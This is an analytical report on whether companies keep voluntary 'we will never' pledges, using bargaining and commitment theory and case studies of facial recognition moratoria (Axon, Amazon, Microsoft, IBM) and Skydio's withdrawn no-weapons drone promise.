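# How Durable Are Technology Companies' "We Will Never" Pledges?

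## What a "we will never" pledge is and why it can be withdrawn

A never-pledge is a public promise by a company or agency not to build, sell or use a technology for a named purpose, when no law requires it to abstain. Makers of drones, facial recognition software, robots and AI models have made such promises. In July 2020, the American drone maker Skydio wrote in its *Engagement and Responsible Use Principles*, "We will not put weapons on our drones." Its chief executive disowned that pledge in June 2026, according to DroneXL's *Skydio CEO Walks Back A No-Weapons Promise On Decoder* (2026).

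The Skydio page is typical of the simplest pledges. It names no penalty, no outside body that can enforce it, and no procedure for changing it. A neighbouring line rules out sales to "repressive regimes" without defining them. Yet pledges this weak can be the main restraint on a contested use of a technology. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital-rights group, argued in June 2026 that whether US police arm their drones currently depends more on companies' internal ethics than on laws.

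### Forms of limit, from weakest to strongest

A company can rule out a use of its technology in several ways, which differ mainly in who can undo them. The examples in the table are invented.

| Form | Example | Who can change it, and how |
|---|---|---|
| Statement of principle | "We will never arm our robots," on a web page | Management, by editing the page or ignoring it |
| Conditional pause | "No sales to police until a national law exists" | Management, by dropping the condition or declaring that events have met it |
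| Usage policy | Published rules that forbid customers to track protesters with the product | The company, by posting a new version or granting an exception |
| Contract term | A clause that lets the supplier cut off a buyer who arms the robot | The two signatories, by agreeing on an amendment; the supplier, by declining to enforce it |
| Product without the capability | A drone with no mounting points and no release mechanism | The company, by redesigning it; sometimes a customer with a workshop |
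| Law | A statute that forbids police to arm drones | The legislature, by voting again |

The ranking is rough, since a closely watched principle may outlast a contract clause that nobody enforces. But the company can rewrite the usage policy and everything above it alone and at any time, unlike the forms below it. Companies also speak of "red lines", meaning uses they will refuse regardless of the customer or the price. A red line can take any of these forms, and its strength depends on which one.

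Contract terms can be undone if everyone with a stake in them can negotiate together. *An Essay on Bargaining* (Schelling, 1956) illustrates this with a house sale. A buyer who values a house at $20,000 wants to convince the seller that he will pay no more than $16,000, so he makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more. The seller can then go to the third party, threaten to sell at $16,000, which would leave the third party with nothing, and offer a modest sum to release the buyer from the bet.

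A no-weapons clause between a robot maker and an army is weaker than the bet. The maker and the army can agree to drop the clause, both would profit from doing so, and the people the robot could be used against have no say. The clause would be harder to drop if it were owed to an outsider, such as a university that licensed the underlying patent. It would be harder still if it were owed to several outsiders, because, as Schelling noted, the cost of bringing many counterparties into the negotiation might become prohibitive.

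Leaving the capability out of the product doesn't rely on anyone's later consent. Schelling's examples of this approach include the time lock on a bank vault and two countries that enforce an agreement not to use an island for military purposes by destroying its usefulness. A company that makes a drone with no release mechanism can still change its mind, but it then has to pay engineers to add one and wait for them to finish.

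A company cannot withdraw a law as it can a pledge, but a law restricts only the uses it covers. In 2022, San Francisco became the first American city to bar its police from using deadly force through robots. EFF considers the ban too narrow to be a model, because an effective policy would also cover drones and the use of less severe force, such as pepper spray and Tasers.

### The commitment problem

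When a company makes a pledge, it gains from having others believe that it will abstain, but when a large order arrives later, it gains from breaking the pledge. Economists call this the commitment problem, and Schelling's essay is one of the founding texts on it. He argued that strength in bargaining often comes from the power to bind oneself through some "voluntary but irreversible sacrifice of freedom of choice". Making the sacrifice irreversible is difficult, and Schelling thought it remarkable that people and nations have no simple, universal way to do it.

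A company can ordinarily make a promise binding by giving someone the right to sue if it is broken. Schelling pointed out that a corporation's "right" to be sued gives it the power to make promises, since without it nobody would lend to the company or sign a contract with it. A never-pledge usually gives nobody the right to sue, although separate laws against deceiving customers cover some false promises.

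That leaves reputation, which Schelling called a potent means of commitment and sometimes the only one. Others must be able to find out both what the company promised and what it then did, or its reputation is not at risk. Reputation also works better with principles than with quantities. A union can hardly insist on a wage of exactly $2.07½, because $2.02¼ would do nearly as well, whereas a principle gives it a clear point at which to stop conceding. This gives a company a good reason to say "never" rather than "rarely".

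Schelling also described how people get out of such positions. Someone who has to give way wants an excuse, preferably a "rationalized reinterpretation of the original commitment" that the other side will accept. A company in that position can leave its pledge in place and reinterpret it, for example by deciding that a device that fires tear gas does not count as a weapon.

### Whether a pledge is cheap talk

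Posting a pledge on a website costs almost nothing. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, argue that even "costless, nonbinding, nonverifiable messages" can carry information that affects what a listener believes. In their main example, a job applicant, Sally, knows whether her ability is high or low, but the employer does not. If she would enjoy the demanding job only if she were good at it, she has no reason to lie, and the employer can believe her. If she wants the demanding job regardless because it pays better, the employer learns nothing from her claim to high ability. If she would like to exaggerate only a little, her statements can still be informative, but only if they are vague, and they must be vaguer the further her interests diverge from the employer's.

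They offer two tests of a statement about what the speaker intends to do. The statement is self-signaling if the speaker wants listeners to believe it only when it is true. It is self-committing if being believed gives the speaker a reason to carry it out. If someone who wants company tells a friend "I'm off to Eatery 2," her statement passes both tests. She has no wish to mislead him, and once he is on his way there, she wants to go there too.

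A never-pledge is not self-signaling, because a drone maker that fully expects to sell armed drones in five years would still like recruits and city councils to believe that it won't. The pledge is partly self-committing, because if engineers join and cities buy on the basis of it, the company would lose something by breaking it. But this gives the company a reason to keep the pledge only as long as those engineers and cities matter to the business.

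A pledge can still be an honest report of what a company's managers intend. Farrell and Rabin remark that people lie less than game theory suggests they should, and they suspect that talk often helps even when it fails the self-signaling test. But even an honest pledge is poor evidence of what the managers or their successors will want later.

### A condition for survival

Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, analyzed when a firm keeps a promise that no court will enforce. They assumed that managers place no value on honesty and that customers all learn of any cheating at once and stop buying. Even then, a firm that sells at cost in a perfectly competitive market will cheat, because it has no future profits to lose. A firm keeps its word only if the present value of the profits it would lose on later sales exceeds the one-time gain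 from cheating.

The same reasoning gives a simple condition for never-pledges. A pledge survives while

R + L + I > G

where R is the business the company would lose through damage to its reputation, L is the legal penalty it expects, I is the cost of losing staff and partners who object, and G is the gain from abandoning the promise. All four are present values, and all four can change after the day of the announcement.

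R may often be small. In Klein and Leffler's model the cheated party is the customer, who can retaliate by shopping elsewhere, but a never-pledge mostly protects other people, such as the protester under the drone. Armour, Mayer and Polo (2015), in *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets*, studied how the share prices of listed firms reacted when British regulators announced penalties against them. In those years the regulators normally said nothing in public until they had finished a case and fixed the fine, which makes the effect of the announcement unusually easy to isolate. The reputational loss averaged nearly nine times the fine, but only where the firm had wronged its own customers or investors. Share prices did not react when the victims were third parties.

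Pollution fits the same pattern. Brady, Evans and Wehrly (2019), in *Reputational penalties for environmental violations*, repeated an older American study and extended it with newer data. In both periods share prices fell when violations came to light, but the loss attributable to reputation was statistically insignificant. These studies cover breaches of law, and breaking a never-pledge is usually legal, so if anything investors should care less about it. The studies also measure only how shareholders reacted. Employees may react quite differently, which is why the condition includes I as a separate term.

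### How a sincere pledge fails

Suppose a robot maker promises never to sell armed robots. Its customers are warehouses and universities, and its managers intend to keep the promise. The figures below are invented and are in millions of dollars. G is what the company would gain by abandoning the pledge in a given year.

| Year | R | L | I | Cost of abandoning (R + L + I) | G |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
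| 1 | 40 | 2 | 8 | 50 | 1 |
| 2 | 35 | 2 | 8 | 45 | 2 |
| 3 | 30 | 2 | 8 | 40 | 4 |
| 4 | 25 | 2 | 8 | 35 | 8 |
| 5 | 20 | 2 | 8 | 30 | 16 |
| 6 | 15 | 2 | 8 | 25 | 32 |

G doubles every year as armies start to buy robots. R shrinks because people forget the promise and new customers never heard of it. Klein and Leffler say in a footnote that forgetful buyers and uninformed newcomers likewise make cheating more profitable. The pledge looks safe for five years, and even in the fifth the company would lose almost twice what it would gain by abandoning it. Nobody at the company has lied, but in the sixth year the gain exceeds the loss and the condition fails.

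The pledge in this example fails mainly because G, the gain from abandoning it, grows. Had G stayed at 1, even the faded reputation would have protected the pledge comfortably. Had R stayed at 40, the pledge would have survived the sixth year, when abandonment would have cost 50 and gained 32, but failed in the seventh, when G reaches 64. A legal penalty of 10 instead of 2 would also have preserved it through the sixth year, by a margin of 1. If the robot had no way to carry a weapon and a redesign cost 20, the net gain in year six would be only 12, well below the 25 that abandonment costs. A gain that keeps doubling eventually exceeds any fixed obstacle, but some obstacles delay abandonment longer than others.

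### Hidden breaches and open withdrawals

The table assumes that the company withdraws its pledge in public and takes the full cost. It could instead leave the promise on its website and quietly sell the armed robots. Then the costs arrive only if somebody finds out, so they have to be weighted by the chance of detection, p. Discovery probably costs more than an honest withdrawal would have, since the company has now deceived people as well as disappointed them. Call the cost of discovery D. A hidden breach pays when

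p × D < G

In year five of the example, open withdrawal would cost 30 and bring in only 16, so it isn't worthwhile. If discovery of a secret breach would cost twice as much, 60, and the chance of discovery is one in four, the expected cost of a secret breach is 15, just under the gain. Concealment therefore becomes worthwhile a year before open withdrawal does. When discovery costs twice as much as open withdrawal, secrecy has the lower expected cost if the chance of detection is below one half, and open withdrawal does if the chance is higher. That chance varies, because a large public contract is hard to hide, while a software setting on a customer's server may never be discovered.

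Corporate climate targets suggest how low the chance of detection can be, though the comparison is loose because they are promises to do something, not to abstain. Jiang, Kim and Lu (2025), in *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes*, followed 1,041 firms whose targets for cutting emissions fell due in 2020. They found that 88 firms missed their targets and another 320 stopped mentioning them without disclosing the result. The press covered only three of the 88 misses, and all three firms had admitted the failure in their own reports. Across the 88, Jiang and colleagues found no significant penalty from investors, the media or environmental rating agencies, although firms had gained better media sentiment and higher environmental scores when they announced the targets. Shares in two of the three firms in the news, FedEx and Kraft Heinz, did fall by roughly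 4 and 6 per cent relative to the market around the time of the articles. Two cases are weak evidence, but they are consistent with Jiang and colleagues' concern that firms that admit failure may suffer more than those that stay silent.

### Five outcomes

Pledges end in more ways than "kept" and "broken", and five codes cover the range. The cases are invented.

- Held: the promise stands and no breach is documented. A camera maker promises never to add face matching, and ten years on its cameras have none that anyone knows of.
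- Narrowed: the promise stands but covers less, through exceptions or a changed definition. A robot maker that ruled out "weapons" announces that the word means firearms, and starts selling a robot that sprays tear gas.
- Bypassed: the promise stands, but customers or resellers do what it rules out. A software firm refuses to sell to police, and a distributor sells them the same software under another name.
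- Lapsed: the promise reached its end date or its condition, and the company did not renew it. A firm suspends sales to police for two years, and in the third year it says nothing and takes orders.
- Reversed: the company withdrew the promise or did what it had ruled out. An AI developer deletes the line that forbids military work and signs a contract with a defence ministry.

One pledge can receive several of these codes over time, since it may be narrowed first and reversed later. A lapse need not involve bad faith. A company that promised to wait for a law, and resumes sales once the law passes, has done what it said. "Held" needs the most caution because it means only that no breach has come to light, so a company that broke its promise undetected would receive the same code as one that kept it.

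## Facial recognition pledges and the reasons they rested on

Facial recognition software converts a picture of a face into measurements and searches a database for the closest match. In 2019 and 2020, several American companies that sold this software to police, or could have, promised to stop or to wait. Their reasons matter as much as the promises. A company that abstains because the software makes too many mistakes implies that it will sell once the software makes fewer, and it will usually decide for itself when that is.

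### Axon's promise of 2019

Axon, the Arizona company that makes the Taser, is the dominant supplier of body cameras to American police. In 2019 it provided cameras and software to 47 of the country's 69 largest police agencies, according to Biometric Update's *Axon pledges not to add facial biometrics to body cameras*. A year earlier it had set up an ethics board of outside experts who could advise it on AI products but could not approve or block them.

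In April 2018 civil rights groups wrote an open letter asking the new board to declare some products "categorically unethical to deploy" (hosted by EFF, 2018). They objected especially to real-time face recognition on body-camera video, because of its chilling effect on constitutional freedoms. More accurate software would not answer that objection and might strengthen it, since people have more to fear from a camera that recognises them reliably. On an earnings call that summer, Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, acknowledged the privacy concerns but emphasised a different reason, that the software was not yet accurate enough to guide police decisions (Biometric Update, *Axon CEO says facial recognition not accurate enough for police body cameras*).

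The board's position was closer to Smith's than to the letter's. The *First Report of the Axon AI & Policing Technology Ethics Board* (2019) concluded that face recognition was not yet reliable enough "to ethically justify its use" on body cameras. The board wrote that nobody should deploy it there at least until it performed far more accurately, and equally well across races, ethnicities and genders. The board left open whether such use could ever be justified and planned to take up that question once the software met those conditions.

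Some of their other requirements had nothing to do with accuracy. They wanted an open and democratic process in each jurisdiction, limits on how far police could customise the software, and evidence of a benefit before anyone discussed adopting a product. They had also found problems with three uses that looked less controversial: identifying a driver who has forgotten a licence, finding missing people, and matching faces against a small "most wanted" list.

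The board asked Axon to commit not to develop face matching products, whether for its cameras or for Evidence.com, its online evidence store. Smith answered that the company "will not be commercializing face matching products on our body cameras at this time", as quoted in AFP's *Police cam maker nixes facial recognition deployment* (2019). He called this consistent with the board's recommendation, but his promise was much narrower. It covered selling the products but not developing them, left out Evidence.com, and applied only "at this time". He also said that Axon's AI team would continue to evaluate the technology and keep the board informed.

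The promise sounded broader when others described it. The Policing Project, a New York University centre that staffed the board, credited Axon in *Leading producer of police body cameras agrees to keep face recognition off* with accepting the board's recommendation in full, including the part about development. The centre later qualified this on its page *Policing Tech / Axon AI Ethics Board*, writing that Axon had agreed "given the current state of the technology". EFF had pointed out within days that Axon had left itself free to include face recognition later, and urged Californians to support a bill that would ban the technology on police cameras.

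"Face matching" was also a narrow term. The board distinguished matching a face to a name from detecting that a picture contains a face, and from re-identification, which recognises the same face when it recurs in a video. Axon was building a tool that used detection and re-identification to blur faces before police released footage, and the board endorsed the tool, according to Government Technology's *Axon Decides Against Facial Recognition for Body Cameras*. This exception protected the people on camera, and nobody seems to have objected.

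### The Edmonton trial

On 2 December 2025, nearly six and a half years after the promise, Axon and the police in Edmonton, Canada, announced that officers would test face recognition on Axon body cameras. The Associated Press reported that about 50 officers would wear the cameras until the end of December, in daylight only, because the police expected darkness and cold to affect the results. The software would look for people on two watch lists. One held 6,341 people whom police had flagged in categories such as "violent or assaultive", "armed and dangerous" and "escape risk". The other added 724 people with at least one serious criminal warrant.

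The officers would not learn of a match while on patrol. Trained colleagues would review the results later at the station. The police said the system might in future warn an officer on a call that a dangerous person was nearby.

The shorter list resembles the "most wanted" use that the ethics board had examined and found problematic in 2019. The longer list goes well beyond that use, since a police flag from an earlier encounter is not a warrant. To find people on either list, the system also had to scan people who were on neither. Gideon Christian, a law professor at the University of Calgary, objected that anyone who walked past a participating officer might be scanned without knowing it. Biometric Update's *Edmonton police failed to get approval for FRT trial* reports his view that the trial turned a tool for watching the police into one for watching the public.

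Alberta's privacy commissioner, Diane McLeod, received the police's privacy impact assessment on the day of the announcement, which left her no time to review it before the trial began. McLeod said the law made no exception for pilots. The police replied that the regulations required them to submit an assessment, not to wait for an answer. She warned that the trial might end before she finished her review, and it did.

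### Smith's case and Friedman's reply

In *Exploring the future of responsible facial recognition on body-worn cameras*, Smith (2025) presented the trial as a continuation of the 2019 decision. He wrote that Axon had "paused" because the technology was not ready, and had continued laboratory research in the meantime. He said that the software had since become significantly more accurate, that the rules for overseeing it were clearer, and that police still wanted it. He cited a Pew survey in which 78 per cent of American adults thought facial recognition could help find missing people. He added that phones, airports and stadiums already used the technology, and he thought Axon was better placed than others to explore it carefully.

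Smith also insisted that Axon was not breaking its word. "This is not a launch," he wrote, describing the work as early field research. He said Axon would deploy the technology only after showing that its benefits outweighed its costs and risks. His argument has some merit, because a laboratory cannot fully reproduce the conditions for a camera worn by a moving officer in an Alberta winter, and a company eventually has to test its software there to learn how it performs. Smith also promised that a person would check every match and that the system would discard the faces of people who did not resemble anyone on the list.

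Barry Friedman, a law professor at New York University and a former chair of the ethics board, was not persuaded. In 2019 he had said of the accuracy problem, "Until that's fixed we don't need to say another word." He now told the Associated Press that Axon should publish its evaluations, because he wanted evidence that the technology had improved since his board judged it too unreliable. He did not object to pilots, but he thought that local legislators should debate the technology first and that neither the police nor a vendor should decide alone. "They found an agency willing to go ahead and they're just going ahead," he said.

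The board's own conditions make it possible to check how much had changed.

| What the board wanted in 2019 | The position when the trial began |
|---|---|
| Far greater accuracy | Smith said that accuracy had improved significantly, but gave no error rates |
| Equal performance across races and other groups | Axon conceded that distance, lighting and angle can reduce accuracy more for darker-skinned people |
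| Evidence of a benefit | Smith cited demand from police and opinion polls, and hoped to learn more from the trial |
| An open, democratic process before adoption | Edmonton's police commission had raised no objection in September 2025, but the public heard of the trial only as it started |
| Limits on customisation by police | Each police agency would choose the people on its own watch list |

Smith could answer that the board's conditions applied to deploying the technology and that Edmonton was only testing it. But he relied most on the first condition, and only Axon had seen the evidence that it had been met.

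"Accuracy" is also an ambiguous standard. The board had asked people to refer instead to false positives, where the software matches a stranger to someone on the list, and false negatives, where it misses someone who is on it. A stricter threshold for declaring a match reduces false positives but increases false negatives. Smith said that Axon would accept some false negatives to keep false positives very rare. But the number of false positives depends on the length of the list as well as on the software. At a hypothetical rate of one false positive per million comparisons, checking 1,000 passers-by against the 7,065 people on the lists would produce about seven false positives. Checking them against only the 724 people wanted on warrants would produce fewer than one. A company can therefore report that its software has improved even if its customers, by adding names, get as many false positives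 as before.

By then Friedman had no formal say, because he and seven other members had resigned in 2022 over Axon's plans for a Taser-carrying drone. Smith said that a newer advisory council had contributed to the decision to go ahead, but the people who had set the conditions in 2019 did not decide whether Axon had met them.

### Edmonton and Axon in 2026

A "critical fault" stopped the trial's facial matching for a week, and the police asked for three more weeks in January, according to Biometric Update's *Corsight revealed as facial recognition supplier for Canadian police bodycam trial*, which drew on reporting by CBC News. It is unclear whether they got them. The recognition software came from Corsight AI, an Israeli company that Axon had declined to name in December, according to the same reporting. Police in Essex, England, had also used Corsight's software, and had paused their deployments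 for a time after an initial assessment warned of possible demographic bias.

Biometric Update also reported that the cameras searched the watch list whenever an officer switched on recording. The scanning was limited to those times, but it covered everyone in view.

According to Taproot Edmonton's *Headlines* (2026), CBC's documents raised further privacy concerns, including wording that could allow the police to share sensitive data. In April 2026, more than three months after the project's planned end, McLeod was still reviewing it. Kate Robertson, a researcher at the University of Toronto's Citizen Lab, argued that the trial had no legal basis, but Ben Henderson, the chair of the police commission, disagreed. Robertson also said the trial was probably the riskiest algorithmic surveillance programme she had seen in Canada (Citizen Lab, *Edmonton Police Trial AI Facial Recognition Bodycams*,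 2026).

The police had planned to give the results to the police commission and a committee of senior officers, who would then consider further tests in 2026, according to Global News' *'Need to do things differently'* (2026). In April, Henderson still expected a police report before any further step. No results have become public since, so the public cannot yet tell how often the software matched the right person or whether it was less accurate for some groups than others, the questions on which Axon had based its 2019 promise.

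Axon does not appear to have started selling face matching. In October 2026 it announced a new camera, the Body 5, with 25 times the AI processing power of earlier models and capacity for future AI features. On the more expensive version, an extra lens lets officers scan a driving licence and search for warrants within seconds. Axon (2026) did not mention facial recognition. Officers with this version can already identify people who hand over a document. If Axon later decides to identify people who don't, limited computing power in the camera is less likely to prevent it.

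### The promises of June 2020

The other well-known promises came in June 2020, during the protests that followed a Minneapolis police officer's murder of George Floyd. IBM announced its withdrawal first, Amazon followed two days later, and Microsoft a day after that. Campaigners had been asking for such promises since May 2018. Crockford and Takei, writing for the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) in May 2021, recalled that Amazon and Microsoft had previously rejected demands to stop selling facial recognition to governments.

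On 10 June 2020, Amazon announced a one-year moratorium on police use of the facial recognition technology in Rekognition, its online service for analysing images and video. It said it hoped Congress would use the year to pass suitable rules. In the same post, it said that organisations such as Thorn, which helps rescue victims of human trafficking, could keep using the service. Congress passed no such rules, and in May 2021 Amazon extended the moratorium indefinitely without giving a reason.

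In January 2024, the news site FedScoop found Rekognition on a US Justice Department list of AI projects. The FBI was starting to use it in Project Tyr to search lawfully acquired images and videos for nudity, weapons, explosives and "other identifying information". Rekognition can label objects without comparing faces, and the list did not mention facial recognition. Computer Weekly's *Amazon defends facial-recognition tech sale to FBI despite moratorium* reports that the FBI declined to comment when asked whether it could use the face functions.

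Amazon replied that it had not relaxed its moratorium. A spokesperson said the moratorium covered police departments' use of the "face comparison feature in connection with criminal investigations", which was much narrower than the "police use" of the original announcement. The reply, as printed, did not make clear whether Amazon counted the FBI as police. Computer Weekly checked archived copies of Amazon's terms of service and found that the limit to criminal investigations first appeared in a copy from 26 June 2020, sixteen days after the announcement. A copy from 24 June did not mention the moratorium.

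Amazon had written the narrow version into its terms within weeks, while the public went on hearing the broad one, so it probably did not invent the narrow version in 2024 to excuse the FBI. The terms also allow police to use face comparison to find missing people. They require law enforcement agencies that use Rekognition in criminal investigations to disclose how they use facial recognition, which suggests that Amazon did not expect the moratorium to stop all of them from using it. No evidence has emerged that the FBI used Rekognition to compare faces. No announcement of an end to the moratorium has come to light since.

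Microsoft promised not to sell facial recognition to American police departments "until we have a national law in place, grounded in human rights". This condition seems stronger than Axon's because Congress, not Microsoft, passes national laws. But Microsoft could influence the outcome, and Crockford and Takei complained that it was actively lobbying on the rules, often against the wishes of civil rights groups. A weak law could therefore release Microsoft from its promise, and Microsoft would decide whether that law was sufficiently "grounded in human rights".

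In December 2025 the Associated Press still described regulation in the United States as the work of states and cities, with the federal government trying to discourage states from regulating AI. Microsoft's condition, a national law, therefore looked no closer to being met than in 2020. No sale to an American police department is publicly known, but the pledge does not cover sales to federal agencies or foreign police forces.

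Crockford and Takei found IBM's announcement the most impressive of the three, because they understood that IBM would stop making and selling facial recognition altogether. But IBM's chief executive had told Congress that the company no longer offered "general purpose" facial recognition software. This difference mattered in 2023, when IBM signed a £54.7 million contract with Britain's Home Office for a biometrics platform that was to include face matching for police and immigration officers. The Verge reported the contract that August, and IBM maintained that it was consistent with the 2020 commitment. A system built to order for one government is arguably not "general purpose", but few people who read about IBM's withdrawal in 2020 can have expected the company to build one.

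Motorola Solutions, Axon's closest competitor in body cameras, has promised the least. In 2019, according to Quartz, Smith cited it as a company that already sold facial recognition to police. In December 2025 Motorola told the Associated Press that it too could put the technology on body cameras but had "intentionally abstained from deploying this feature for proactive identification" because of its ethical principles. It did not rule out doing so later. The statement describes only past conduct, so Motorola could start selling the feature tomorrow without contradicting it. It would have more reason to do so if Axon began to win contracts with the feature, since the two companies bid for the same customers.

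### Outcomes and weak points

The table gives each pledge its outcome code as of late 2026.

| Company | What would end the promise | What it never covered | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Axon | Better technology, in Axon's judgement | Research; blurring tools; products other than body cameras | Lapsed |
| Amazon | One year at first; now nothing specified | Finding missing people; police work other than criminal investigations | Narrowed |
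| Microsoft | A national law | Federal agencies; police outside the United States | Held |
| IBM | Nothing specified | Software that is not "general purpose" | Narrowed |
| Motorola | Nothing specified | Any future use | Held |

Axon's pledge could be coded in more than one way. Axon has kept the literal promise not to commercialise face matching, because no such camera is on sale. But if Axon had agreed not to develop the products, as the Policing Project's broader account has it, then it has reversed the pledge. "Lapsed" best fits Smith's explanation. He described the 2019 decision as a pause until the technology improved, and then announced that it had improved enough for Axon to resume.

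Axon's pledge was weak mainly because its reasons could expire. The board had asked for "far greater accuracy" but gave no number, so outsiders could not check whether Axon had met the standard. Axon would have found it harder to declare on its own that it had met a published maximum error rate, measured for each racial group by an independent laboratory. But the software keeps improving, so it would eventually have met even that standard. The civil rights groups' objection to mass identification would apply however accurate the software became. Axon never adopted that objection, and it is hard to imagine a company doing so while it hoped to sell the product.

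A pledge can outlast its expiry date, as Amazon's did when the company renewed its one-year moratorium. But Amazon gave no reason for the extension, so outsiders had no way to argue that ending the moratorium would be premature.

The exceptions mattered less than one might expect. Amazon announced its exception for anti-trafficking groups in the same post as the moratorium, so readers could judge it for themselves. Axon was equally open about continuing its research. That research may have helped Axon start its Edmonton trial sooner, but the trial used another company's recognition software, so a promise to do no research of its own might not have delayed it by much.

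Narrow definitions are harder to spot because the public tends to assume a word has its ordinary meaning. "Police" sounds as if it includes the FBI, and a promise to leave "facial recognition" sounds as if it rules out building a face-matching system for a government. In both cases, most people learned of the narrower meaning only when a contract became public.

The Edmonton Police Service had made a promise with the same weakness. When it bought an earlier facial recognition system, NEC's NeoFace Reveal, it said it would use the system only to compare suspects' photographs with mugshots. Its *Facial Recognition* page still says that it will not use "the solution" for surveillance or apply it to live streams. The promise counts as held because it covers NEC's product and the body cameras used Corsight's, but a resident who read that page before December 2025 would hardly have expected an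 officer's camera to check passing faces against a list of 7,000 people.

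## Police drones: when customers want what the maker ruled out

Skydio knew its next customers would be government agencies when it published its no-weapons promise on 13 July 2020, the same day it launched the X2D, a drone for the military. The company had started out selling consumers a drone that would follow and film them. But government work was already a significant part of its success, according to DroneLife (2020), and Hollister's *Skydio says it’s not pivoting away from consumer drones* mentioned contracts with the US Air Force, the Army and the Drug Enforcement Administration.

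Adam Bry, Skydio's chief executive and co-founder, went further in conversation than the company did in writing, telling Hollister that Skydio also would not work with a company that planned to arm its drones. He said drones belonged in emergency response, "not active surveillance", and called that "a pretty clear line". He added that shipping a product and then disclaiming responsibility for it was "not our approach".

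"We will not put weapons on our drones" could mean only that Skydio's own staff will not fit weapons, which leaves customers free to do so, or that Skydio will also try to stop customers. Bry's remarks suggested the second meaning, as did another of the principles, in which Skydio promised to act against misuse if its products fell "into the wrong hands". But Skydio can hardly have counted the US Army as the wrong hands, since it also wrote that the world would be worse if leading technology companies refused to work with government.

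*Skydio Mission and Responsible Use Principles*, an essay by Bry published with the principles, bases them on the tenets that companies must confront the misuse of their products and that private industry "should not be the final arbiter of appropriate conduct". These tenets conflict when a free government wants a use that the company considers misuse. Bry did not explain which would prevail.

### From hobbyists to soldiers and police

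Skydio courted the police with free drones. More than 30 public agencies accepted them in 2020, the technology site Input reported the next year. In March 2021 Axon became the exclusive provider of Skydio's drones to law enforcement, according to The Verge's *Taser maker Axon teams up with Skydio to sell drones*. By April 2026 Skydio had more than 1,200 public safety agencies as customers, according to its own press release (Skydio, 2026).

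Military sales grew too. *Dual-use tech*, a profile of Skydio by the British campaign group Privacy International, dates the company's first large Army contract to 2022. The contract was for short-range reconnaissance drones and was worth $100 million over five years. In August 2023 Skydio stopped selling to consumers, although Bry had told Hollister in 2020 that more consumer products were on the way. By 2024 more than half of its scheduled bookings came from defence customers. The Army moved the reconnaissance contract to a competitor that year but kept buying from Skydio. In March 2026 it ordered more than 2,500 of the newer X10D drones for $52 million, according to Robotics Press' *Skydio X2 Launch Marked the Pivot Point From Consumer Novelty*.

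Meanwhile, soldiers had begun to arm the drones. Privacy International traces the Army's experiments with grenades on the X2D to at least February 2023, less than three years after the promise. In June 2025, DroneXL reported that soldiers at the Grafenwoehr training area in Germany had dropped live M67 grenades from an X10D using a 3D-printed release mechanism. Bry later recalled that some people at Skydio wanted the company to stop the experiments, but it did not.

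At that stage the Army had bypassed the pledge, but Skydio could still have argued that it had kept its word, because the Army had attached the grenades. Enforcing the pledge's broader meaning would have required Skydio to confront a customer in the market that supplied more than half of its bookings. In 2020, confronting the Army would have put much less of its business at risk.

Bry's two other 2020 assurances, about consumer drones and the line between emergency response and surveillance, fared no better. At the "No Kings" protests in New York, DroneXL's editor watched police drones made by Skydio hover over the crowd, come down for new batteries and return to the same spot. In 2026 Bry still described police drones as narrow and precise tools. Jay Stanley of the ACLU disputes that, pointing to patrols and event monitoring, according to The Dispute Index's *Skydio CEO's police-drone claims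 challenged by ACLU's Jay Stanley* (2026).

### Bry's case against red lines

In June 2026 Nilay Patel, the host of the Decoder podcast, asked Skydio's CEO, Adam Bry, whether he had told the military of any uses that the company would not allow. Bry replied that he had "gotten some things wrong" in this area. He said Skydio had made statements that led people, inside and outside the company, to believe it would prevent the military from arming its drones, but he did not say it had broken a promise. The exchange is in The Verge's *Skydio CEO Adam Bry on why Silicon Valley shouldn’t draw red lines*.

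His argument starts from accountability, since voters can remove the politicians who command the armed forces but not the managers of a drone company. The military employs lawyers and policy staff to think about the rules for using force, and a soldier in a trench bears the consequences of going without a weapon, while an engineer in a Silicon Valley office has no mandate to make these decisions and doesn't bear their consequences. The argument is stronger when a government has few suppliers, because one supplier's refusal then comes close to a veto. Skydio is in roughly that position, since the United States has banned new foreign-made drones and left Skydio's as the main alternative.

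Bry added that restrictions suffer from adverse selection because they hinder only the most scrupulous users. The US military would probably obey a supplier's terms of service or buy elsewhere, while terrorists and hostile states would ignore them.

This second argument proves less than Bry wants. It shows that a pledge will not disarm terrorists, but Skydio's pledge limited only Skydio and, at most, its customers. If the US military would obey the terms, they would restrain the customer most likely to arm the drones. Skydio also promised in 2020 not to sell to repressive regimes. A hostile state could evade that red line by buying through a middleman, yet Bry did not suggest dropping it.

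Patel raised a better objection to the argument from accountability. Deciding what the military may do is different from building the equipment to do it, and a company can decline an order for a grenade dropper. The government could still buy one from another company or make its own, as the soldiers in Germany did. Bry answered with the point about adverse selection, which does not address Patel's distinction.

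He had changed his mind less than the headlines suggested. He had already argued in his 2020 essay that elected governments should have the last word. At least where the customer is the American military, he gave up his other tenet, that a company must itself confront misuse. He told Patel that five years earlier he had worried that public opposition would be a big barrier to police drones, but it had not materialised. Employees who had been uneasy about police work in 2020 had mostly come to accept it. In terms of the survival condition, both the reputational cost R and the internal cost I had turned out lower than he feared.

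### Which elected government?

Patel had asked about the military, but Bry made a similar argument about police surveillance. He said that city councils have to approve all of Skydio's police contracts, that sheriffs are elected, and that residents can see on a public dashboard where each drone flew and what ground its camera covered. He pointed to Flock Safety, a maker of licence-plate readers, whose contracts some cities have cancelled after residents objected. Bry never said that police should be free to arm Skydio's drones.

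The record in Las Vegas weakens this. Ben Horowitz, whose venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz has invested in Skydio, gave $6.3 million to the foundation that supports the city's police. The money was for Skydio drones and equipment from another company in the firm's portfolio. Privacy International notes that because the drones were a gift, they avoided the competitive bidding and budget scrutiny of an ordinary purchase.

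In EFF's reply to Bry, *Lawmakers Must Act Now to Prevent Armed Police Drones*, Guariglia (2026) argues that few laws govern armed police drones. If so, a supplier who defers to the democratic process will in most places have no decision to follow, and will end up deferring to the police department. A federal aviation rule forbids drones to carry dangerous weapons, but Guariglia expects exemptions. He also points out that domestic police tend to adopt military equipment, such as surveillance balloons.

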